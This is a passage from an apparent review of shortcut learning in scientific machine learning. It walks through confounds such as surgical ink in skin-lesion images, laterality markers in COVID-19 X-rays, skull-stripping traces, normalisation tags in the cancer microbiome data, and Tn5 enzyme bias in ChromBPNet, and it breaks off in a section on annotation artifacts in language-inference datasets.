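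Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, examined whether saliency maps could measure a classifier's reliance on a confound such as ink across a whole dataset. They trained one network on skin photographs in which ink appeared in 58% of the melanomas and 48% of the benign moles, and another on a selection in which it appeared in 66% of every class. They used a third network to locate the ink in each image, then averaged the saliency of the inked pixels for each diagnosis. The two classifiers had similar held-out AUCs, 0.757 and 0.746. Ink saliency varied more between diagnoses in the first classifier (variance 0.007) than in the second (0.003), as one would expect if the first relied on ink more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

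Pfau and colleagues got a clearer result from a partial-input test, in which they replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour. The classifier trained on unbalanced data kept its original diagnosis for 52% of the images, although the lesion was gone. The one trained on balanced data switched to "Other", a catch-all category, for 79%. They also found that some ways of computing and averaging saliency failed to predict when ink would cause errors.

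Rulers, which doctors sometimes include to show a lesion's size, are another suspected confound. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reviews earlier findings that ruler marks and black frames correlated strongly with whether a lesion was malignant, and that models trained on such data made more errors on images with these artifacts. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) uses test images in which rulers were digitally added to photographs of otherwise unmarked lesions, which allows the same kind of before-and-after comparison as with ink.

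Skin lesion datasets may contain confounds other than ink and rulers. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the lesions from images in two public collections, ISIC and the Atlas of Dermoscopy. They first blacked out the inside of each lesion, then covered its outline with a rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to hide the lesion's size, leaving about 30% of the image or less visible. They trained new networks at each stage, and even those from the last stage did much better than chance. They also did better than the AUC of 0.67 that a group of German dermatologists had reached on a different set of intact images. Entirely black images gave an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level.

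Some information about lesion size may have survived, because the largest lesions needed larger rectangles. Because Bissoto and colleagues retrained the networks, their experiment also does not show how much an ordinary network uses the surroundings, only that the surroundings predict the diagnosis. Still, networks given only maps of the structures dermatologists look for did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin.

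*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) labelled seven likely confounds: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. None correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Networks might combine many weak cues, but the paper considers it more likely that they rely on confounds that are harder to find. Counterfactual edits can't settle which explanation is right until someone identifies a new candidate confound to edit.

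In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 collection, which is still in use, and found dark corners or borders in 9,187, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621. They published masks of the affected pixels, so other researchers can measure saliency on these artifacts or cover them up without locating them first.

### COVID-19 chest X-rays

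During the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these teams had taken their positive and negative X-rays from different sources. Any systematic difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. To find out what networks learn from such data, DeGrave et al. trained their own on two datasets, using a design common in the published work.

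| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from figures in scientific papers and from websites | 112,120, from the NIH hospital in the United States |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

These are the sizes of the collections before the researchers removed unsuitable images, such as side views. They meant Dataset I to resemble the data used for the published models. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test, since both halves came from the same region and were published by the same research team. But the halves still came from different years, and one came from a single hospital while the other came from several.

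The networks trained on Dataset I did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on Dataset II. More surprisingly, networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own held-out X-rays and poorly on Dataset I, so collecting all of Dataset II's images in one region had not solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain it. The labels could also have meant different things, because X-rays printed in scientific papers probably tend to show visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when a patient's lungs are clear. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish data so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop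 remained.

#### What the saliency maps and translated images showed

The external test suggested a shortcut but didn't identify it, so DeGrave and colleagues turned to saliency maps. They used a variant of integrated gradients that averages results over many real images instead of using a single baseline. Their baseline images were X-rays without COVID-19 from the training data.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, which suggests that the networks had learned something about the disease. But the maps also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters or symbols that distinguish the patient's left and right sides, whose style differed between sources. In images taken from papers and websites, they also highlighted arrows and other annotations. The map for one positive X-ray was brightest in the two bottom corners, and in the map for another, only the diaphragm stood out. Radiologists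 don't normally look for COVID-19 at the image borders, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues attribute these highlights to differences in how patients stood and in the direction of the X-ray beam, although a map shows only where the important pixels are, not which of their features matter.

They then trained two image-translating networks, one to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Two more networks learned to distinguish the translated images from real ones, which pushed the translators to change anything that differed between the groups. Training also penalized the translators when an image translated to the other group and back didn't match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

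The translators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease would. They also added or removed laterality markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. Two quite different methods therefore pointed to the same features, but they provide different evidence. The translators were trained on the X-rays alone, without the diagnostic networks, so their changes show which shortcuts were available in the data but not whether a network used them. To test that, DeGrave and colleagues ran the diagnostic networks on the translated images, and the networks' predictions reliably changed. Because the translators had altered the lungs, markers and borders together, this still didn't show how much each one mattered.

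#### Swapping the markers

To isolate the effect of laterality markers, the researchers swapped the markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. They measured the change in the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. For the negative X-ray, the log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to move a predicted probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. For the positive X-ray, the log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

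Any cut-and-paste edit might change a network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size between the two images. In the positive X-ray, no random swap lowered the odds as much as swapping the marker did (p = 1/1,001). In the negative X-ray, four random swaps raised the odds more than the marker swap did (p = 5/1,001).

The control makes it unlikely that the network was reacting to just any pasted rectangle. A random patch is usually less conspicuous than a marker, so the control alone can't rule out a reaction to any bright object. But such a reaction would not explain why each marker moved the prediction towards the group it came from. The figures come from a single pair of X-rays, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect, but not how often markers determine the diagnosis.

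The saliency maps had also highlighted the shoulders and collarbones in positive X-rays, where they tended to sit at the top edge of the image. The researchers cut this region out of a negative X-ray and moved it to the top corners. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose roughly 700-fold (6.57 in log odds), and only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect. The saliency map highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so a map of the original X-ray would not have suggested that their position mattered, although maps of other patients' X-rays did.

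### Shortcuts that carry over to other hospitals

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found several shortcuts that might keep working. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, worked well on both datasets. Both datasets also showed the same difference in patients' positions between positive and negative X-rays.

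Suppose a network diagnoses COVID-19 only from the direction of the X-ray beam, using no information about the lungs. At two hospitals, the beam enters from the front in 80% of positive X-rays and 30% of negative ones. The network ranks a positive and a negative X-ray correctly when the positive one has a front beam and the negative one a back beam, which happens in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. In another 38%, both have the same beam direction and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75 at both hospitals, and external testing at the second would not reveal the confound.

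DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared on the external test and shared shortcuts could account for some of the rest. Reliance on shared shortcuts would lower the genuine share, but the researchers didn't measure by how much. They showed that these shortcuts were available and that a network responded to one of them, the position of the shoulders.

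In another example, Bissoto and colleagues trained skin-lesion networks on ISIC images with the lesions blacked out, then tested them on Atlas images altered the same way. The networks still beat chance, so what they had learned from the surroundings carried over to a separate collection. Zech and colleagues had warned of similar problems with common medical practices, such as using portable scanners for sicker patients or chest drains for collapsed lungs. A model that detects these practices may work at many hospitals but be of little use for finding undiagnosed patients.

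Better data helped COVID-19 models, but their scores on data from other hospitals are still hard to interpret. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from British hospitals. The networks did adequately on British patients, including those of a Leeds hospital trust left out of training, but poorly on X-rays from Granada, Spain. The drop could reflect a shortcut, but the labels also differed. In the British data, an X-ray was positive if the patient tested positive between 14 days before it and 28 days after it, while the Spanish data allowed only 24 hours either way. The better result in Leeds doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The researchers automatically labelled British X-rays from before 2019 as negative, so traces of older equipment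 might have predicted a negative result in Leeds as well.

### Alzheimer's disease and skull stripping

Software can also introduce a confound after the scan. Before training a network on brain scans, researchers often run a skull-stripping program that removes everything except the brain from the image. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) suspected that this step leaves traces that help networks recognise Alzheimer's disease. They took 990 MRI scans of patients and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex from a widely used database, and kept each person's scans together when splitting the data.

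They trained the same type of network on eight versions of the scans. Half showed the whole head and half showed only the stripped brain. Some kept the full range of greys, while others were binarised, meaning each point became black or white depending on whether its brightness exceeded a threshold. Binarising removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps much of the brain's shape.

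| Version of the scan | Accuracy, whole head | Accuracy, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Full greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Binarised, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Binarised, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Binarised, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy typically varied by 4 or 5 points between training runs, so the differences within the skull-stripped column are small. Tinauer and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the points of the scan. For the stripped brains, most relevance lay along the edge of the tissue. The maps for the binarised versions correlated with the map for the greyscale version at 0.51 to 0.58, while the maps for whole heads correlated with it at 0.23 or less.

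The researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, in which the networks rely mainly on the brain's volume and shape and on features that skull stripping introduces. The evidence is stronger for volume and shape than for skull stripping. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline is at least partly an intended signal. A bright edge on a relevance map looks the same whether the network detects this shrinkage or the way the skull-stripping program cuts around a shrunken brain. Binarising the scans doesn't separate the two either, because it leaves the cut edge in place.

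Skull stripping raised the greyscale accuracy by more than 10 points. It may have added a cue, but it may also have helped by removing irrelevant tissue that a small network would otherwise have had to learn to ignore. New networks were trained on each version of the scans, so the similar accuracies show that a network can do without the contrast between grey and white matter, but the greyscale network may still have used it. A more direct test would strip the same scan with two different programs and check whether a trained network changes its diagnosis. Without such a test, this case is better evidence that the networks don't need the tissue contrast than that they rely on a technical confound.

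### Predicting one biomarker through another

In the most recent case, the confound is biological rather than technical. Doctors use biomarkers, such as mutations in a tumour, to choose cancer treatments. Measuring biomarkers takes a molecular test, so researchers have trained models to predict them from ordinary microscope slides. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such models isolate the biomarker they are supposed to predict. The study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the trade magazine Clinical Lab Products.

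Subgroup tests revealed the problem. Accuracy for one biomarker varied substantially with the status of other biomarkers that tend to occur with it, and with clinical characteristics of the tumour. For example, tumours with mutation A might usually also have mutation B, while only B visibly changes the tissue. A model trained to find A would then learn to recognise B. It would score well on a mixed set of tumours, but among tumours that all have B, it couldn't distinguish those with A from those without it. The tag reader fails within a single hospital for the same reason.

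Dawood and colleagues also compared the models with what a pathologist can already infer from routine features, such as the tumour's grade, a rating of how abnormal its cells look. For several biomarkers, the models added only modestly to this. The researchers conclude that the models can't yet replace molecular tests but, used with caution, could help doctors decide which patients to test first. Three reviewers had concerns about the support for some claims in the first version, according to the review file from Nature Biomedical Engineering, which published the paper after revisions.

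Neither an external test nor a saliency map is likely to reveal this kind of shortcut. If A and B occur together in most patients, the model will do about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. A saliency map would probably highlight tumour tissue whether the model had learned A or B, and a pathologist might find that reassuring. The subgroup test can show which one the model learned, but only if a laboratory has measured both biomarkers in the same patients.

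## Case reports from genomics and other molecular data

Unlike images, many molecular datasets are tables in which each column represents a named feature, such as a gene or a genus of bacteria. A biologist can check which columns a classifier weighs most heavily and notice any that make no sense. Researchers came to suspect a set of nearly perfect cancer classifiers in this way.

### The cancer microbiome

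In 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that different types of cancer have distinctive communities of microbes. Their data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. The sequences are short stretches called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore and colleagues used the program Kraken to look up the reads that had not matched the human genome in a database of microbial genomes. This produced a table of 17,625 samples and 1,993 genera, in which each entry was the number of reads from one sample assigned to one genus.

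The samples came from many hospitals and sequencing centres, so the researchers normalised the counts to remove batch effects before training any classifiers. They found a distinctive signature in 32 of 33 cancer types, and most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. For 20 cancer types, they also built classifiers that used microbial DNA in patients' blood, which suggested a new kind of diagnostic test.

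Gihawi, Ge and colleagues report in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) that they became concerned when they saw which genera the classifiers used. Some had never been reported in humans and were known only from the ocean, plants or extreme environments. They did not consider this a fatal flaw by itself, but it led them to compare the original counts for these genera with the normalised values.

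#### How normalisation tagged the cancers

The classifier for adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, gave its highest weight to the virus genus *Hepandensovirus*. In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads from this genus, and the remaining one had two. But after normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of this cancer had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. Flagging every sample at or below this value would catch 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flag about 0.4% of the other samples.

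Gihawi and colleagues could not tell exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. An invented example shows one way batch correction can create such a tag. Suppose centre 1 sequences two kidney cancers and centre 2 sequences two lung cancers. Microbe X is present in all four samples and microbe Y in none. The average count over both microbes is 7 at centre 1 and 11 at centre 2, so a crude correction adds 4 to every count from centre 1 to make the averages equal.

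| Sample | Centre | X, raw | Y, raw | X, corrected | Y, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 1 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Kidney cancer | 1 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| Lung cancer | 2 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

In the raw counts, no cutoff on either microbe separates the two cancers. After the correction, any sample with a value above 2 for microbe Y is a kidney cancer, although the raw counts contain no reads from Y. The correction used only the centre, not the cancer type, but each centre handled just one cancer, so the correction still tagged samples by cancer type. Testing on held-out samples would not reveal the problem, because they would have gone through the same correction and have the same tags.

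Gihawi and colleagues tested how accurate a classifier could be with only the tags. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw counts could not distinguish one cancer type from another. They then replaced the zeros with the published normalised values and ran the original team's code to train new classifiers. Across 32 cancer types, these classifiers had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90. For 14 of the types, the new classifier's AUC was at least as high as the original classifier's.

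This is an extreme partial-input test with newly trained classifiers, so it doesn't show how much the original classifiers used the tags. The original classifiers' feature weights give some evidence of that. For head and neck cancer, for example, the feature with the highest weight was *Mulikevirus*, which had no reads in any of the 906 samples of tumour, blood and normal tissue.

The researchers used the classifier's weights to decide which features to examine, but they also needed the raw counts. An analyst with only the classifier and the normalised table would have seen an odd virus with values around 3.08 and might have taken it for a discovery.

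#### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Gihawi and colleagues also found that most of the raw counts were wrong. The original team had relied on TCGA's own matching to remove human reads, which missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million per sample in the three cancer types that the critics checked. The microbial database included many draft genomes, which are unfinished assemblies that sometimes contain human DNA mislabeled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so a human read that matched this mislabeled DNA counted as bacterial.

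The critics removed additional human reads and compared the remaining reads with a database containing only complete bacterial genomes and the human genome. The counts for the three most abundant genera in bladder cancer fell sharply.

| Genus | Average reads per sample, original | Average reads per sample, re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
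| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

They traced the error in a single bladder tumour, for which the original table listed 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads. When they compared the tumour's leftover reads with a database of only *Streptococcus* genomes, 1,434,287 reads matched, and 98.1% of those also matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database reduced the *Streptococcus* matches to 10,792.

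Checking the feature list for implausible entries would probably not have exposed this error. *Streptococcus* is a common human bacterium, so nobody would be surprised to see it in a cancer classifier, but nearly all the reads assigned to it were human.

#### The reply and the retraction

The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the normalisation program had never received the cancer types. They also trained separate classifiers on the raw and normalised counts within each of seven sequencing centres. The two kinds of classifier had equivalent AUCs and ranked the genera similarly.

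This is good evidence that normalisation added little information within a centre. But Y in the invented example also adds no information within a centre, because it has the same value in every sample from that centre. It becomes informative only when samples from different centres are pooled. The original classifiers used pooled samples. So did the classifiers that Gihawi and colleagues built from empty data, and a comparison within centres doesn't explain their accuracy. Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledge that sequencing centres and hospitals contributed different mixes of cancers, and that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have indirectly introduced information about cancer type, but they consider the practical effect minimal.

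The team found human contamination in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their main database, or about 1%. Classifiers within each centre did about as well after the team removed every genus with an affected genome. However, even a few contaminated genomes can produce many false matches when a sample contains millions of human reads. The program used to find contamination may also have missed some of it. A more sensitive program that the team developed found twice as many contaminated genomes in the second database from their original study.

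Sepich-Poore and colleagues attribute the lower counts in the re-analysis mainly to a more complete human genome, which was not available in 2020 and lets researchers filter out more human reads. This is a fair defence of their conduct but not of the original counts, because a read removed by matching against a better human genome was probably human.

Their strongest argument is a new analysis of the archive. They filtered out human reads more strictly, applied the critics' own method to 15,512 samples, and kept 294 genera, most of them with known links to humans. Classifiers trained to tell the cancer types apart had an average AUC across pairs of types of 0.97 for tumours and 0.94 for blood. Classifiers trained on raw counts within single centres also did better than chance, which makes it harder to attribute the results entirely to the 2020 normalisation. But different hospitals supplied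 different cancers even to the same sequencing centre, so bacteria that contaminated the samples during handling could also predict the cancer type. Limiting the analysis to human-associated microbes doesn't exclude bacteria from staff members' skin.

*Nature* has since retracted the 2020 paper (Lewandowski, 2026, *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science*). More than a dozen other studies had used its data. One of them included *Methanothermus* in a model of breast cancer survival. Gihawi and colleagues describe this microbe as living in very hot deep-sea vents, and they found no reads from it in their own analysis of breast cancer samples.

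Lewandowski takes the case as a warning that models can learn reproducible artifacts, but not as a reason to disregard all microbial signals in samples with little microbial DNA. The 2020 classifiers are no longer credible evidence that cancers have distinctive microbes. Some cancers may still have them, and the original team maintains that they do. Settling the question would require samples in which the hospital and the sequencing centre don't predict the cancer.

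External tests could help, but they are rare in this field. Lewandowski cites a review of 102 studies that used gut microbes to classify people. Only 12% of the studies reported an AUC on an independent test set.

### Cancer prognosis and sequencing centres

TCGA has also caused problems for models that don't use microbes. Tommy Tang's article in a bioinformatics newsletter, *Your Machine Learning model learned the noise* (2026), describes a study of inherited gene variants in TCGA, in which the variants identified differed by up to 30% depending on the sequencing centre. The affected genes included BRCA1, which is important in breast cancer. A model trained on such data could learn to recognise the centre, much as single-cell models can encode a cell's batch or donor.

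Tang also discusses a 2023 *Cancer Cell* paper by Howard, Kather and Pearson, who asked whether multimodal deep learning, which combines several kinds of data such as microscope slides and gene activity, improves cancer prognosis or just reflects batch effects. According to Tang, they showed that models trained on TCGA's slides can learn to infer the hospital that submitted a sample instead of the tumour's biology, which inflates the models' accuracy.

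Adding a second kind of data could make confounding by hospital worse. Suppose patients at hospital A tend to live longer than patients at hospital B, perhaps because A sees them earlier. A model can identify the hospital correctly 80% of the time from slides alone, and 95% of the time from slides and genetic data together. The combined model would predict survival better than the slide-only model even if the genetic data contained no information about the tumour. Cross-validation that keeps each hospital's samples in the same fold guards against this. If the combined model's advantage disappears under this test, it probably came from recognising the hospital.

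### Enzyme bias in maps of open DNA

Most of the DNA in a cell is tightly packed with proteins. The open stretches often contain switches for nearby genes. Proteins called transcription factors operate these switches by binding to short sequence patterns, or motifs. Researchers often map the open stretches with ATAC-seq. They add an enzyme, Tn5, which cuts DNA wherever it can reach it, and count the cuts at each position. A bound transcription factor shields the DNA underneath it, which leaves a small dip in the counts called a footprint.

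Tn5 also cuts some DNA sequences more readily than others, so the counts depend on the sequence as well as on how open the DNA is. *Correcting nucleotide-specific biases in high-throughput sequencing data* (2017) shows that reads from ATAC-seq and three other common methods are biased toward particular DNA bases around their start, and that the pattern differs between methods.

A neural network that predicts the cuts from the DNA sequence can therefore do well by learning Tn5's sequence preferences. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) first trained a network without correcting for these preferences. It took in 2,114 letters of DNA and predicted the total number of cuts in the middle 1,000 and their distribution over the positions, or profile. On chromosomes left out of training, the predicted totals had a correlation of 0.70 with the measured ones. The predicted profiles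 were nearly as accurate as the noise in the data allowed. The network's AUC for distinguishing open regions from background was 0.98.

None of these scores revealed a problem, because Tn5 had cut the held-out chromosomes too. A test on ATAC-seq data from another laboratory would probably not have revealed it either, since that laboratory would have used the same enzyme.

#### What attribution and motif discovery found

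Pampari and colleagues used an attribution method to score each DNA letter's contribution to each prediction. For predictions of the total number of cuts, the high-scoring letters formed the motifs of well-known transcription factors. For predictions of the profile, many of these motifs scored lower, and several high-scoring letters matched no known factor.

Scores for single sequences are hard to generalise from, so the researchers also used a motif discovery program, which aligns short high-scoring stretches from many sequences and groups similar ones into motifs. In 30,000 open regions, the motifs for the total counts again belonged to known transcription factors. Several motifs for the profile did not, and the most prominent of these closely resembled the known sequence preference of Tn5.

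They repeated the analysis on data from DNase-seq, which uses a different enzyme, DNase-I. One of the profile motifs now matched the preference of DNase-I, but it was less common and had less influence. The artifact in the network changed with the enzyme used in the experiment, which is strong evidence that it came from the enzyme and not the cell.

The artifact was easier to recognise than a bright corner on a saliency map because the program combined thousands of examples into a single pattern, and because researchers already had catalogues of transcription factor motifs and of the enzymes' preferences. A motif that matched neither catalogue could have come from an unknown artifact or an unknown transcription factor, and researchers could not have used attribution to tell which.

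#### Freezing a model of the bias

To correct the problem, Pampari and colleagues trained a smaller network only on closed background regions, where transcription factors should not be bound. Tn5 still cuts there occasionally, and where it cuts depends mostly on its sequence preferences. The smaller network could therefore learn these preferences without learning much about gene regulation.

The researchers then checked this bias model with the same attribution and motif discovery methods. If some background regions are slightly open, the bias model could learn real transcription factor motifs, and the correction would remove part of the intended signal. Users of the software can check for this in a quality report, such as the *k562 overall report*. If the motifs don't look like the enzyme's, users lower the limit on how many cuts a background region may contain and retrain the bias model.

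When Pampari and colleagues ran the bias model on open regions, it predicted much of the profile's shape but not the total number of cuts (correlation with the measurements: −0.16). This agrees with the attribution results, in which the enzyme's motif appeared in the profile scores but not in the scores for the total.

ChromBPNet combines the bias model with a larger network, and its training has two stages:

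1. The researchers freeze the bias model, so that its weights can no longer change, and scale its predictions to fit the data as well as possible.
2. They train the larger network to explain whatever the bias model leaves unexplained. For example, if the bias model already predicts three times as many cuts at one letter as at its neighbours, and the data show the same ratio, the larger network has nothing to add there.

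After ChromBPNet is trained, its bias model is disconnected and only the larger network is used. With the bias model attached, ChromBPNet predicted the measured cuts about as well as the ordinary network had. Without it, the predictions should fit the measurements less well, because the measurements still include the enzyme's preferences. Held-out accuracy would therefore be higher for the version with the artifact, just as it was higher for the tag reader than for the lung reader in the two-hospital example.

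#### Checking the correction

Pampari and colleagues reran attribution and motif discovery on the larger network alone, using an immune cell line. The Tn5 motifs, which had dominated the results before the correction, no longer appeared. The remaining motifs belonged to transcription factors that are important in these cells.

They also ran a behavioral test, inserting a motif into many random DNA sequences and averaging the predicted profiles. Inserting a Tn5 motif changed the uncorrected predictions but not the corrected ones. As a negative control, they inserted the motif for GATA1, a transcription factor that these cells don't produce and that therefore can't leave a footprint. The uncorrected model still predicted a footprint, identical to the bias model's, while the corrected model predicted none. This test directly shows that the uncorrected model relied on the enzyme's preference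 and that a user could have mistaken the result for biology.

The researchers also compared the two enzymes by measuring how much ATAC-seq and DNase-seq profiles differed in the same regions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The measured profiles differed by 0.81, partly because of random noise. Predictions from uncorrected models, which smooth out the noise, differed by 0.58, and corrected predictions differed by 0.26. Both sets of predictions were smooth, so most of the drop from 0.58 to 0.26 probably came from removing the enzymes' preferences.

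The same checks exposed flaws in other corrections. Pampari and colleagues trained networks on data that two established programs, TOBIAS and HINT-ATAC, had already corrected, but some of the enzyme's influence remained in the motifs and the predicted footprints. A bias model trained on purified DNA, without the proteins that normally package it, also failed to remove all of the bias. Someone who trusted these programs would have no reason to expect an enzyme motif in the network.

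*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (2026) repeats the check on fruit fly embryos with a different attribution method, PISA, which scores the effect of every input letter on every output position and displays the scores as a grid. Tn5's preference affects only nearby cuts, so it appears as a diagonal band, whereas a transcription factor's motif affects a wider region and appears as a vertical stripe. In the uncorrected model, the band overshadowed the stripes of three motifs for the factor Zelda. The bias model's grid had only the band, and the corrected model's had only the stripes.

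ChromBPNet is still in use. For example, *AutoNovo* (Shor and Venugopalan, 2026) uses it as one of three models for designing and scoring artificial DNA sequences.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Researchers could recognise the Tn5 motif because they already knew which sequences the enzyme preferred. A feature that could come from either the disease or the laboratory is harder to interpret. In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, an analysis of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples.

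Dying cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente, processes both the sequence of these fragments and their methylation, a pattern of chemical marks that varies between cell types. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had the disease. The patients and healthy participants were similar in age and sex.

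Goodfire trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. To find out what the classifier used, Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation but not to fragment length.

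#### The test on a second cohort

The researchers built a much simpler classifier to test whether fragment length alone could predict the disease. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They ranked the regions within each person to reduce batch effects. They then ran feature selection on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 features chosen at least 90 times.

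They tested this classifier, and others built from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from, on 25 people from another cohort.

| Features | AUC on the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length barely excludes chance. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so 25 people are too few to establish that fragment length works better in new cohorts.

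The external test provides some evidence against an artifact specific to the Oxford samples, because the second cohort differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample handling. But as with the COVID-19 networks, a shortcut can still work on the second cohort if patients' blood was handled differently from healthy people's blood in both cohorts. On a separate set of Parkinson's patients and healthy people, the final classifier had an AUC of 0.51, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease. The Parkinson's samples had their own collection procedures, though, so this result doesn't rule out an artifact in the Alzheimer's cohorts.

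Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can identify the features behind a prediction but can't show whether they reflect the disease or how people collected the data. It names fragment length as a possible example.

#### How blood handling changes fragment length

DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. When a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between the spools, so a typical fragment in the blood is about 167 letters long. But the fragments can also change after the blood is drawn. White blood cells in the tube start to break down and release long pieces of DNA, which lowers the share of short fragments. Enzymes in the blood may also keep cutting the DNA. The type of tube, the temperature and the delay before the cells are separated from the plasma can all affect these processes. Laboratory kits for extracting and preparing DNA also recover some lengths better than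 others.

Suppose patients give blood at a memory clinic, where the tubes wait six hours for a courier, while healthy volunteers give blood at a research centre that processes it within an hour. Fragment length would then predict the diagnosis even if the disease did not affect fragment length. Ranking the regions within each person would remove a change that affected all regions equally, but not necessarily the effect of leaking white blood cells, because their DNA breaks in a different pattern across regions than DNA from other cells.

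An experiment could draw several tubes of blood from each person at the same time and vary the delay, the tube type and the temperature. If a person's score changed with the handling, the classifier would be relying on handling effects. This would be a counterfactual edit of a real sample, much like marking skin with surgical ink.

However, a classifier could be sensitive to handling and still detect a real effect of the disease. To test whether the disease itself changes fragment length, researchers would need to collect blood from new patients and healthy people at the same clinics, under one protocol, and process the tubes in random order without knowing the diagnoses. If fragment length still separated the two groups, handling could no longer explain the difference, though other influences, such as the patients' medication, might. If the difference disappeared in a large enough study,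 the nine features had probably led Goodfire to a technical confound.

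## Case reports from language data

Confounds in text are often easier to recognise than those in X-rays or DNA, because anyone can read the words. Much of the research concerns natural language inference. In this task, the label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it leaves the question open.

### How crowd workers left traces

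Two widely used datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, came from crowd workers who received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. SNLI's guidelines gave the workers these examples for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

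Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers imitated the example hypotheses in their instructions. This would explain why "animal" and "outdoors" predict entailment in SNLI and why many neutral hypotheses add a purpose, as the example about the stick does. Workers also seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

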